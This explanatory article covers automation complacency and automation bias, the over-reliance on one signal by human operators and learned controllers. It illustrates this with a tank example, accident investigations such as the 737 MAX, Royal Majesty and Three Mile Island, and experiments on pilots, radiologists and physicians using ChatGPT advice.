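# Automation complacency and over-reliance on a single signal in AI-controlled systems

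## What does it mean to rely too much on one signal?

Relying too much on one signal means acting on one source of information about a system without using another that would have shown the first was wrong. The source may be a sensor reading, a warning light or a recommendation on a screen. Aircraft, refineries, power stations and a growing number of cars run under automatic control, usually with a person who is supposed to take over when the automation fails, and both the person and the machine can make this error. Psychologists have studied the human form of the problem, at first mostly in aviation, under the names automation complacency and automation bias. Engineers who train robots see a similar-looking problem in control programs that learn from data. The resemblance is partly misleading, because a busy supervisor and a trained program leave evidence unused for quite different reasons.

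### A tank with a stuck gauge

Suppose a tank is 8 meters high and has a floor area of 10 square meters. A pump fills it at 60 cubic meters an hour while a pipe drains it at 50. A float gauge measures the level, and a controller runs the pump until the gauge reads 6 meters. An employee in the control room watches the gauge's reading on a display. One morning the float jams at 5 meters. The gauge still reads 5 meters, which is a normal level, so the controller keeps the pump running and the employee sees nothing to worry about. The tank overflows three hours later.

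Flow sensors on the two pipes would have exposed the fault. Together they imply a level:

level = starting level + (inflow − outflow) × time ÷ floor area

With these figures the water rises 1 meter an hour, so an hour after the float jams, the calculation gives 6 meters and the gauge still shows 5. Comparing the two detects the jam slowly, because after five minutes the difference is only 8 centimeters, which could be a ripple or a small measuring error. The calculated level would also be a poor replacement for the gauge. If each flow sensor can be off by 2 percent, the calculated level can drift by up to 22 centimeters an hour, and within a day it could be wrong by more than half the height of the tank. It therefore makes sense to control the level using the gauge and keep the flow sensors to detect the rare times when the gauge is wrong.

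The employee in this example is an *operator*, the person who supervises an automated system and must step in when it fails. A *signal* is any single source of information about the state of the system, such as a sensor reading, a warning light or an automated recommendation. A *cross-check* compares one signal with another that would not fail for the same reason. Comparing the float with the flow sensors is a cross-check because a jammed float does not affect the flow sensors.

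In chemical engineering, a material balance compares the flow into a unit with the flow out of it. BP's refinery in Texas City needed one on March 23, 2005, when operators were starting up a distillation tower. The tower's level indicator showed about 7.9 feet of liquid when the true level was 158 feet, according to the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007). The control system displayed the two flows on separate screens and did not calculate a balance between them. The tower overfilled, and the explosions and fires that followed killed 15 people.

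### Controllers that learn their job

The tank's controller could be a single handwritten rule, such as to pump until the gauge reads 6 meters. Rules like that soon become inadequate when the job is to drive through traffic or pick up unfamiliar objects. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) points out that the designer has to extract useful features from a mass of sensor data of several kinds, and then work out how those features should translate into motor commands. A *learned controller* avoids both difficulties because it is a control program that acquired its behavior from data or from trial and error instead of handwritten rules.

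One common way to produce such a program is *behavioral cloning*. An expert does the task while a computer records the sensor readings and the expert's actions at each moment. Training then adjusts the program until its output for the recorded readings is as close as possible to what the expert did. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, treat this as ordinary supervised learning, the technique used to train a program to label photographs from examples that people have labeled. For the tank, the recordings would hold the gauge reading, both flows and the pump setting that a skilled operator chose, and training would bring the program's setting closer to the operator's.

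*Reinforcement learning* needs no demonstrations. The program tries actions and receives a numerical reward, say one point for every minute the level stays near 6 meters and a large penalty for a spill. Training makes actions that lead to more reward more likely. The goal is to maximize the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ is a number, usually just under 1, that makes later rewards count for less.

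*LeRobot* (2026), a paper on an open-source library for robot learning, points out that cloning doesn't require anyone to design a reward and reduces risky experimenting on real robots. Developers increasingly use cloning to build robot foundation models, which are large models meant to work across many tasks and even different robot bodies.

Neither method includes an instruction about which readings the finished program should act on. Training determines that, and the program can end up relying on one convenient input. This reliance is also harder to see than a rule someone typed into the code. In the traditional design that Gammelli and colleagues describe, a separate stage combines the sensor data into one estimate of the robot's situation before the system chooses an action. Newer designs often use a single model to go straight from sensor readings to actions, so an engineer may not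 find any specific place where the program compares its gauge with its flow sensors.

### Complacency and automation bias

*Automation complacency* occurs when a person monitoring an automated system checks it less often than a reasonable standard requires and performs visibly worse as a result, missing the system's failures or noticing them late. This definition comes from Parasuraman and Manzey's (2010) review of the experimental literature, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*.

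Complacency requires all three conditions. A train passenger who never looks at the speedometer is not complacent, because monitoring the train is someone else's job. We can say an operator checks too rarely only if we have some idea of how often is enough. If the tank's procedures call for a flow comparison every hour and the operator makes one per shift, the operator falls short of that standard. The shortfall must also have a visible effect, such as a missed fault or a late response. In everyday English, "complacency" suggests smugness or laziness, but the definition requires neither. Researchers dispute whether the concept is sound at all.

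*Automation bias* is the use of an automated cue or recommendation to make a decision instead of searching for information oneself. It leads to two kinds of error, which Skitka defines in *Automation*, her final report to NASA on work with the psychologist Kathleen Mosier.

An *omission error* is a failure to act because the automation gave no alert. For example, a driver who relies on the low-fuel light runs out of fuel because the bulb has burnt out, even though the fuel gauge has shown empty for miles. A *commission error* is acting on automated advice that is wrong, as when a driver follows the navigation system the wrong way down a one-way street.

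Skitka's definition of a commission error covers both following an automated instruction without checking it against anything else and following it despite seeing contrary evidence. For example, a driver told to turn onto a no-entry road may never have looked for a sign, or may have seen it and turned anyway. A larger sign would help in the first case but probably do little in the second.

In practice, complacency and automation bias are hard to separate. The tank operator who did nothing because no alarm sounded made an omission error, and may well have done so because of a habit of not looking. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. This is one reason to use these terms only for people, since a learned controller that acts only on the gauge has no attention that can lapse. After training, it applies the same calculation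 to its inputs every time unless someone retrains it.

### Who is relying on the gauge?

In the tank story, the operator and the controller both relied on the float, but either could also have compared the gauge with the flow sensors. The effect of a jammed float would then depend on who made the comparison.

| Who relies on the gauge alone | What happens after the float jams |
|---|---|
| The operator | The controller finds the gauge and the flows in conflict and stops the pump. The operator's habit goes unnoticed until the controller itself fails. |
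| The controller | The pump keeps running. An operator who compares the flows every hour finds a gap of about a meter and shuts it off with some two hours to spare. |
| Both | Nothing interrupts the filling, and the tank overflows after three hours. |

The last arrangement has no protection against a jammed float, although automatic control and human supervision look like two layers of protection. Watching the display more closely would not help, because it would show 5 meters for the whole shift. Anyone who counts on a human supervisor as a safeguard therefore has to ask where the supervisor's information comes from.

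### Two readings from one source

A plant manager worried about the tank might add a second display, or an alarm that sounds at 7 meters. If both take their reading from the float gauge, they *duplicate* the signal. The second display helps if the first screen breaks, and the alarm helps if the operator has stepped away. Neither helps if the float jams, because both will repeat its error.

On December 11, 2005, a tank gauge at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England, stopped registering while petrol was still flowing in. The tank had three alarms set at successively higher levels, and all three depended on that gauge. *Buncefield*, the account of the accident by the British regulators, the COMAH Competent Authority, explains that none of the alarms could sound because the frozen reading stayed below every threshold. A separate high-level switch, designed to close the valves on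 its own, could have stopped the filling, but it was inoperable that night.

Whether two signals are independent also depends on the fault. In many cars, a single float in the fuel tank controls both the fuel gauge and the low-fuel light. The gauge is a good check on the light if the bulb burns out, but not if the float sticks, because then both are wrong. The driver then has to estimate the remaining fuel from the distance driven since the last fill-up.

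Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when several supposedly independent signals fail for the same reason. In early 1969 the US Atomic Energy Commission asked reactor manufacturers to examine their designs for such failures. The systems that fail together are usually identical, according to *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), guidance from today's US regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Digital systems can be vulnerable when their redundant parts have the same design, run copies of the same software, or share resources such as a network or a power supply. By that reasoning, a second float gauge of the same make would protect the tank better than a second display, but less well than flow sensors, which work on a different principle.

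A shared cause can make two faults coincide much more often. Suppose the gauge fails on one day in 1,000 and the flow comparison is out of order on one day in 100. If the two faults are independent, they coincide about once in 100,000 days. Now suppose one gauge failure in ten comes from something that also disables the flow comparison, such as a computer fault that freezes every reading at its last value. The two faults then coincide about once in 9,200 days, roughly eleven times as often, even though the gauge fails no more often than before and the flow comparison hardly more often.

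### When is reliance excessive?

An operator relies too much on one signal when they don't use an available independent signal that would have shown the fault. An operator can reasonably use a gauge as the main guide if it is right on 999 days out of 1,000, since recalculating the level every few minutes would leave little time for anything else.

Those conditions exclude many judgments that could be made only in hindsight. If the tank had no flow sensors, its overflow would count against the designers, and it would be unfair to call the operator over-reliant. The same would be true if the sensors were too inaccurate to clearly contradict the gauge after three hours of filling.

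Laboratory studies can create these conditions. In one of Skitka's experiments, participants worked with an automated aid and a set of gauges on the same screen. The experimenters told them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always accurate, so following the aid when the gauges contradicted it was clearly a mistake.

In real control rooms, it can be hard to say whether a signal was "available". At Texas City, the flow readings were on separate screens, and an operator had to combine them and work out the balance without help. A glass tube for viewing the tower's level directly was too dirty to read. The CSB concluded that the control board operator had no working and accurate measure of the level that day. Strictly, the conditions were met, because he did not use evidence that was in the system. But the harder a signal is to find and interpret, the more responsibility shifts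 from the person who missed it to the people who designed the display.

Availability is easier to determine for a learned controller, because a reading either is or is not among the program's inputs. A controller relies too much on one signal if it receives both flow readings at every step but keeps the pump running when they contradict the gauge. If its designers never connected it to the flow sensors, its failure to use those readings is a limitation of the design.

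## Which accidents followed from trust in one signal?

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights, an automatic function pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor, while a matching sensor on the other side of the nose gave a very different reading. Investigators have documented similar failures on a cruise ship, on an airliner landing at Amsterdam and in the control room of a nuclear power station. In every case, evidence of the fault was available on the spot.

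### How MCAS worked

The function on the 737 MAX was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. It responded to the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. A wing stalls, or loses lift, when this angle gets too large. Boeing found that the MAX's engines, which were bigger than those on earlier 737s, tended to push the nose up further when the angle was already high. Certification rules did not allow the pilot's controls to get lighter as the aircraft neared a stall. Boeing also wanted the MAX to handle enough like its predecessor that pilots would need no simulator training. It added MCAS to solve both problems by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

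KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian safety committee's final report on the first crash, describes the original design. The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, which are vanes on the left and right of the nose that turn with the airflow. It also has two flight control computers. Only one computer ran MCAS on a given flight, and it received the angle of attack only from the vane on its own side. The left computer took charge when the aircraft powered up, and after that the two alternated from flight to flight. MCAS then followed these steps:

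1. If the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and the angle of attack was above a threshold that depended on speed, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down by up to 2.5 degrees.
2. Once the angle fell below a reset threshold, MCAS moved the stabilizer back.
3. A pilot could stop or reverse the movement at any time with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, which also reset MCAS.
4. If the angle was still high five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS commanded another nose-down movement, starting from wherever the stabilizer then was.

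The sequence ends by itself when the vane works, because lowering the nose reduces the angle of attack. If the vane reads far too high, the angle never appears to fall, and the system pushes the nose down again after every reset.

Each full push moved the stabilizer 2.5 degrees at about 0.27 degrees a second, so it took a little over nine seconds. The stabilizer could travel only 4.2 degrees in the nose-down direction, so two full pushes without correction would take it to its limit. Partial correction only delayed this. If the pilots reversed 2 degrees of each push, half a degree would remain each time, and the stabilizer would reach its limit during the fifth push.

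Pulling back on the control column did not stop MCAS either. On other 737s, pulling back interrupts any electric nose-down movement of the stabilizer. Boeing had to disable that protection while MCAS was active, because MCAS had to lower the nose while the pilot was pulling back.

### Two flights with a false reading

The day before Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in Indonesia on October 29, 2018, an engineer replaced the left sensor on the aircraft, a 737 MAX. The replacement read about 21 degrees higher than the right sensor, most likely because a repair company had miscalibrated it. Flight 610 from Jakarta was the aircraft's first flight of the day, so the left computer was running MCAS.

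As the aircraft lifted off, the captain's control column began to shake, a stall warning triggered by the same left sensor. The false angle also corrupted the captain's airspeed and altitude readings, and alerts appeared because they no longer matched the first officer's. MCAS began to act when the crew retracted the flaps. It pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about the last six minutes, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). The captain kept countering it with the trim switches, then handed control to the first officer without explaining how much trim the aircraft needed. The first officer used too little. The pull on the column reached 103 pounds, but the aircraft still descended. All 189 people on board died.

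As a cross-check, the first officer asked the air traffic controller what altitude and speed the radar screen showed. But the aircraft itself was transmitting the altitude on the screen, so it was not an independent reading. The speed was ground speed, which differs from airspeed whenever there is wind.

Comparing the two vanes' readings would have exposed the fault. Boeing had specified an alert, AOA DISAGREE, for when the readings differed by 10 degrees or more for 10 seconds. Because of a software error, the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which about 20 percent of airlines had bought. Lion Air had not bought the display, so the alert did not work on its aircraft. Boeing found the software error in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety and scheduled the correction for 2020.

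The alert would have helped the crew, and the mechanics who had worked on the aircraft the night before, diagnose the problem. It would not have stopped MCAS, and its procedure required no action from the pilots. KNKT lists the alert's absence among the factors that contributed to the accident.

A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same false reading the previous evening and landed safely. MCAS activated 12 times over 3 minutes and 40 seconds before they solved the problem by using two switches to cut power to the stabilizer motor. Their captain did not mention the shaking column or the use of the switches in the log, so the mechanics in Jakarta and the crew of flight 610 had little warning of what the aircraft might do.

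Shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off on March 10, 2019, the left reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right. *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, a summary of the Ethiopian investigation on the aviation safety website SKYbrary, reports that the first officer's displays stayed correct. By then Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had instructed pilots to use the two cutoff switches if this happened. The crew apparently did so after the second MCAS push, but the stabilizer was well out of position and the engines were still at takeoff power. Turning the stabilizer by hand would have taken more force and time than they had. The flight recorder shows the electric trim working again about half a minute before impact, which suggests that someone had switched the power back on. MCAS then pushed the nose down again, and all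 157 people on board died in the crash.

Investigators disagree about the crew's part in the Ethiopian Airlines crash. Ethiopia's final report gives MCAS as the cause. The NTSB and its French counterpart, the BEA, objected that the pilots had also used too little electric trim and had not reduced engine power. The NTSB believed the existing procedures would have allowed them to recover. The Lion Air flight that landed safely supports the argument that crews could recover from a false reading. It also shows that even a crew that correctly identified the problem could take a long time to do so.

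### What Boeing assumed about pilots

FAA guidance allows a failure to be more likely if its effects are less severe. Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", which allows a probability of about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour. The next more severe category, "hazardous", allows only 1 in 10 million, and designers generally need two sensors to meet that limit.

KNKT estimated that an angle-of-attack sensor on the MAX failed about once in a million hours. That rate was acceptable for a failure rated "major" but ten times too high for one rated "hazardous". The estimate is rough because it comes from one failure in a young fleet. Boeing's figures for all 737s suggest a lower rate. They show 25 stall warnings around takeoff, mostly due to such sensors, in more than 240 million flight hours, or one in just under 10 million hours. Under a "hazardous" rating, relying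 on a single sensor would have been unacceptable by KNKT's estimate and borderline by Boeing's figures.

The rating depended on how pilots would react. Boeing assumed that they would readily recognize the movement, counter it with the normal controls, trim away the extra force at once and, if necessary, follow a memorized procedure. In line with FAA guidance, it expected them to respond within three seconds. The captain of flight 610 responded to the first push in less than two seconds by pulling back on the column, but he used the trim switches only after MCAS had been moving the stabilizer for 10 seconds. Boeing's assessment relied on pilots reacting quickly to the cause of the force as well as to the force itself.

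Boeing had tested the assumptions in a simulator by moving the stabilizer directly, without simulating a false angle of attack. The test pilots felt a heavy column and saw the trim wheel turn, but they had no stall warning or disagreeing displays to deal with. The NTSB concluded that the assessment had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect a crew's response.

During development, Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the stabilizer from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees to improve handling at low speed. It reviewed the hazard after the change and kept the rating, but KNKT found that the simulator tests had never included a movement to the new limit. Boeing's engineers and test pilots had also discussed repeated activations. They judged these no worse than a single activation because they assumed pilots would fully correct each push before the next.

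Some people at Boeing had seen signs of trouble. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) cites a 2012 simulator test in which a pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic". In December 2015 an engineer asked by email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single angle-of-attack sensor. The following June, a colleague wrongly assured another employee that MCAS would shut down immediately if the reading was faulty. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and its judgments of Boeing are harsh, but these details come from the company's own records.

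Boeing had already built a version of MCAS with more protection for the Air Force's KC-46 refueling tanker. That version used at least two sensors and moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and pilots could stop it by pulling back on the control column. After the crashes, Boeing changed MCAS on the MAX to use both of the plane's sensors.

On the original MAX, the computer running MCAS received a reading from only one vane, so it could not compare the two. The Lion Air crew could not compare them either, because their displays showed neither reading. They also did not know that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of the flight manual with the FAA's permission.

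### A cruise ship 17 miles off course

The *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston on June 9, 1995. About 52 minutes later, the antenna cable of its GPS receiver came loose. The receiver switched to *dead reckoning*, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, speed and compass heading. Dead reckoning doesn't account for wind or current, and wind and sea slowly pushed the ship west. The next night it ran onto a shoal near Nantucket with 1,509 people on board, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

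The receiver indicated the change by chirping for one second and then showing the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a screen about three inches high. It also marked its position data as invalid, but the autopilot was not programmed to check for that mark and kept steering by the data. The officers knew what the letters meant, but all of them testified that they had not seen them.

The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) describes how several apparent checks on the ship's bridge repeated the same error. The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they copied the coordinates from the GPS receiver. An alarm was set to sound if the GPS position and the autopilot's own dead reckoning differed by more than 200 meters. But once the GPS antenna cable was loose, both positions came from the same compass and speed log, so they stayed almost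 identical however far the ship drifted.

A separate receiver for Loran-C, a navigation system that used radio stations on land, could have exposed the drift. The error grew by an average of about half a mile an hour, reaching 17 miles after about 33 and a half hours. GPS and Loran-C normally differed by half a mile to a mile near Bermuda, so comparing them in the first hour or two would have shown little. If the drift was steady, the gap would have been close to 10 miles by the next morning.

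The chief officer testified that he had compared the GPS and Loran-C positions at 5 and 6 o'clock that afternoon and found them about a mile apart. This is hard to reconcile with the error of at least 15 miles that the captain discovered after the grounding, and the NTSB concluded that the officers had not been deliberately cross-checking the two systems. The second officer, who was on watch when the ship ran aground, said he regarded Loran-C as a backup in case GPS failed, so he would have consulted it only after learning of the failure in some other way.

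The ship also had a shallow-water alarm, which the crew usually set to sound when there were 3 meters of water below the keel. On this voyage it was at zero, the setting for harbors. At the usual setting, it might have warned them as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

As the ship approached land, the officers interpreted what they saw to fit the GPS position. The chief officer assumed a radar echo was the buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes, although he didn't see the buoy itself. The echo probably came from a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 17 miles to the west. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the captain that he had, partly because the GPS showed the ship on course. Lookouts then reported red lights, and later blue and white water dead ahead, but the second officer took no action. The NTSB attributed the grounding to the officers' overreliance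 on automation, but also to the cruise line's training and the design of the bridge equipment.

### Two altimeters and no comparison

The automation on the *Royal Majesty* had only one position to use, whereas two parts of the automation on Turkish Airlines flight 1951 used different sensors, and nothing reconciled their readings. The Boeing 737-800 crashed short of the runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport on February 25, 2009, and nine of the 135 people on board died.

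The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height by bouncing radio waves off the ground. During the approach, at almost 2,000 feet, the left one began to read minus 8 feet. The autothrottle, which controls engine power, used the left altimeter, so it reduced the engines to idle, as it should just before touchdown. The autopilot was using the right altimeter, which worked correctly, and continued along the normal approach path. As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot kept raising the nose to stay on that path, until the wing was close to stalling.

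The crew could have noticed the problem from their airspeed, which was falling well below the target, from the unusually high nose, and from displays showing that the autothrottle had gone into its landing mode. The Dutch Safety Board suggested that they missed these signs at first because they expected idle power, as the aircraft had joined the approach path from above and had to lose both height and speed. They were also still completing their landing checklist. When the stall warning came, at about 460 feet, the first officer pushed the throttles forward, but the captain then took over and the autothrottle pulled them back. By the time the crew applied full power, the aircraft was too low to recover.

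### The light at Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania opened to reduce the pressure in the reactor's cooling system, and then stuck open. A light on the control panel went out, and the operators concluded that the valve had closed. The light was working as designed, but it showed only whether the valve was receiving electrical power to open, so it went out when the power went off, even though the valve was still open.

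Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The temperature in the pipe beyond the valve was high, but the operators knew the valve had been leaking before the accident and attributed the heat to that leak. The tank that collected the escaping water had its own pressure and temperature gauges, on a panel behind the main controls. Pressure in the reactor was also falling.

The emergency cooling pumps started automatically because of the low pressure. The operators cut them back because the water level in a single tank, the pressurizer, seemed to show that the system had too much water. That level rose even as the reactor lost water. A supervisor who had recently arrived finally had the crew close a backup valve. About half the reactor core had melted by the end of the accident. The presidential commission that investigated it criticized the operators' actions, but also their training and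 the design of the control room.

### Recent cases

In November 2025 Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors, which people with diabetes wear on the arm, could read too low for long periods. Someone who trusted a falsely low reading might eat too many carbohydrates or skip insulin. Abbott had received reports of 736 serious injuries and seven deaths that might be connected with the fault. An insulin pump that relies on such a sensor could likewise give too little insulin. A finger-prick blood test is an independent check, but the wearer needs a reason to do one.

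The official record on learned controllers leaves more questions open. In October 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a camera-based driver-assistance system that uses neural networks. The agency had identified four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. Opening an investigation does not establish that the cameras were at fault, but the conditions illustrate a possible common-cause failure, because glare and fog can impair the driver's view at the same time as the camera's.

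### Who relied on the false signal?

In the tank example, the operator, the controller or both could rely on one signal. The four older cases fit these three categories, though not always neatly.

| Case | Who relied on the false signal | Evidence that could have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX crashes | The controller | The right angle-of-attack sensor |
| Three Mile Island | The operators | Pipe temperature, drain-tank gauges |
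| *Royal Majesty* | Both | Loran-C, water depth, buoys and lights |
| Turkish Airlines 1951 | The controller directly, and the crew through their trust in the autothrottle | The right altimeter, airspeed |

When only the controller relied on the tank gauge, an attentive operator had about two hours to step in. The 737 MAX pilots had minutes, during which they struggled with the controls and a series of alarms. They noticed almost at once that something was wrong, so a clear diagnosis would have helped them more than greater vigilance. MCAS also had a limited design, in the sense used earlier, because the computer in charge never received the second reading.

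At Three Mile Island, the automatic pumps responded correctly to the falling pressure, but the crew turned them down. A controller with better information can protect a plant from a mistaken operator only as long as the operator doesn't override it.

Investigators know how each accident ended, so the neglected evidence stands out far more than it did at the time. For this reason, some researchers object to explaining accidents by complacency at all. Accident reports also cannot show how often people or machines rely on one signal without harm. For example, the captain of the Lion Air flight on the evening before the crash reported disagreeing airspeeds and altitudes, which the airline's duty manager took for an ordinary technical problem. If the next flight had also landed safely, the false reading might never have appeared in an accident report.

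## How often do people miss failures they are supposed to catch?

In experiments, the share of automation failures that people detect ranges from zero to nearly 100 percent. It tends to be low when people have other work to do at the same time, or when the automation makes a specific recommendation that is plausible but wrong. Accident investigators mostly see the failures that people missed, but experimenters can also count the ones people caught, because they choose when the automation fails and watch everyone who had a chance to notice.

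### Three tasks at once

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people in two experiments with a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. In the main experiment, each participant kept a drifting marker on target by hand, managed the fuel supply and monitored a set of engine gauges. An automated routine also monitored the gauges and corrected most malfunctions, and the participant had to notice the ones it missed.

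For some participants, the routine caught the same number of malfunctions in every 10 minutes of four 30-minute sessions, either 14 of 16 or 9 of 16. For the others, it switched between these two levels every 10 minutes. Participants whose routine stayed constant, at either level, detected 33 percent of the malfunctions it missed, while those whose routine varied detected 82 percent. The difference emerged after about 20 minutes.

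Heavy workload alone cannot explain the 33 percent detection rate, since the other group had the same three jobs and did far better. The malfunctions were also easy to see, because people who had only the gauges to watch detected nearly all of them, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. The high miss rate occurred only when people had competing tasks and the routine's reliability stayed constant. The other group's 82 percent also provides the standard needed to apply the definition of complacency, because it shows what people could detect under the same workload.

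Even the better routine in this experiment missed a malfunction every five minutes, a rate that would be unacceptable in most real systems. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) therefore had the automation fail only once in a half-hour session. Participants were less likely to notice the failure when it came near the end of the session than near the beginning, and when they had other tasks to do. A single failure is more realistic, but it yields only one hit or miss per person, so the detection rates are much less precise.

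Experienced professionals can also miss failures when they use automation. In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tested experienced air traffic controllers in a simulation of "free flight", a proposed system in which pilots would share decisions about their routes with controllers. An automated aid warned of aircraft on conflicting paths. When the aid was reliable, the controllers performed better with it and found the work less demanding. In a second experiment the aid was imperfect, and the controllers were better at detecting a particular conflict without it. The result concerns only one conflict, but it comes from qualified controllers doing a version of their own job.

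### Acting on a wrong recommendation

People in all three studies made omission errors, meaning they failed to notice something the automation had left out. Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues studied what pilots do when the automation gives them false information.

Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, gave airline crews in a simulator contradictory signs of an engine fire. An electronic checklist that sensed the state of the aircraft suggested shutting down engine 1, but the engine instruments showed that engine 1 was recovering and that engine 2 had the worse damage. Of the crews with the electronic checklist, 75 percent shut down engine 1, compared with 25 percent of the crews with a paper checklist. Since the situation was confusing even without a wrong suggestion, the effect of the electronic checklist is the 50-point difference, not the full 75 percent.

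In a later study, *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had 25 airline pilots fly a simulator with modern computer displays. At one point a message warned of an engine fire, while the other engine indications stayed normal. Every pilot who got the message shut the engine down, though the pilots told the researchers afterwards that such a message alone would not be enough to establish that there was a fire. The pilots also missed about 55 percent of the events in which the automation failed without an alert, for example by not carrying out a change they had entered.

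About two thirds of the pilots remembered seeing at least one other sign of the fire, although the simulator had shown none. Mosier and colleagues describe these remembered signs as cues the pilots expected to be there. A pilot who sincerely tells accident investigators that they checked a warning against the instruments may therefore be wrong. A similar false memory could explain the chief officer's doubtful testimony about Loran-C on the *Royal Majesty*, though nobody can now establish whether it does.

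All the pilots in the 1998 study flew with automation, so the study could not show how they would have done without it. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) added that comparison. In that study, 80 student volunteers used a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid (Aviation Today, 2000). The aid announced events that needed a response and recommended what to do.

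When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students who faced the same events without an aid. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 percent of the time. This is one of the clearest measurements of automation bias because the students knew that the gauges were always accurate.

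Skitka notes in her report to NASA that participants with an aid did modestly better on the events it handled correctly. Whether such an aid does more good than harm depends on how often it fails. If it raises the response rate by 5 percentage points on events it announces and lowers it by 38 points, from 97 to 59 percent, on events it misses, the gains and losses balance when it misses about 12 percent of events. Below that rate, people with the aid respond to more events overall, but a designer would also have to ask whether the events the aid misses are the dangerous ones.

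### Doctors with wrong advice

Radiologists who read mammograms have long used software that marks suspicious areas on the image. *Effects of Incorrect Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Output on Human Decision-Making in Mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) describes a study using a set of cases with an unusually large share of the software's mistakes. When the software had left a cancer unmarked, readers who saw its output were correct 21 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for readers who worked without it. These cancers were difficult to find even without the software, but seeing its output seems to have more than halved the readers' chance of finding them.

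The same group later analyzed a larger trial with 50 readers and 180 cases in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (2013). For the 44 less discriminating readers, the software raised detection of relatively easy cancers by 1.6 percentage points. For the six most discriminating readers, it lowered detection of difficult cancers by 14.5 points. Six readers are too few for a precise estimate, but the result is a reason not to assume that the most skilled people are the least likely to be harmed by such software.

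A more recent study by Dratsch and colleagues suggests the opposite about experience. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the study. The 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, after seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

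| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group kept twice as much of its accuracy as the inexperienced group, but still got most of these cases wrong. The table has no column for radiologists working alone, so each drop in accuracy includes both the loss of a correct hint and the harm from a wrong one.

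The same limitation affects the best-known trial with language models. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult conventional resources and recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

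Three assessors scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians who received unaltered advice averaged 84.9 percent and those who received flawed advice averaged 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The correct leading diagnosis was named in 90.5 percent of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1 percent with flawed advice.

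Those averages cover all six cases, only three of which contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the adjusted difference on the flawed ones was about 28 points. Participants could also choose whether to consult the model, and about 70 percent of each group did, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research. Physicians who never opened the recommendations were unlikely to be misled by them, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

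The trial shows that physicians did worse with bad advice from ChatGPT than with good advice, and that 20 hours of training and a free choice of whether to look at the advice did not protect them from the planted errors. Because everyone had access to ChatGPT, the trial does not show how much worse they did than they would have done without AI.

### Supervising a coding agent

A physician who consults a chatbot still makes the diagnosis. But a person who uses an AI agent, which carries out a whole task by itself, often sees only the finished work and decides whether to accept it. This is close to the tank operator's position.

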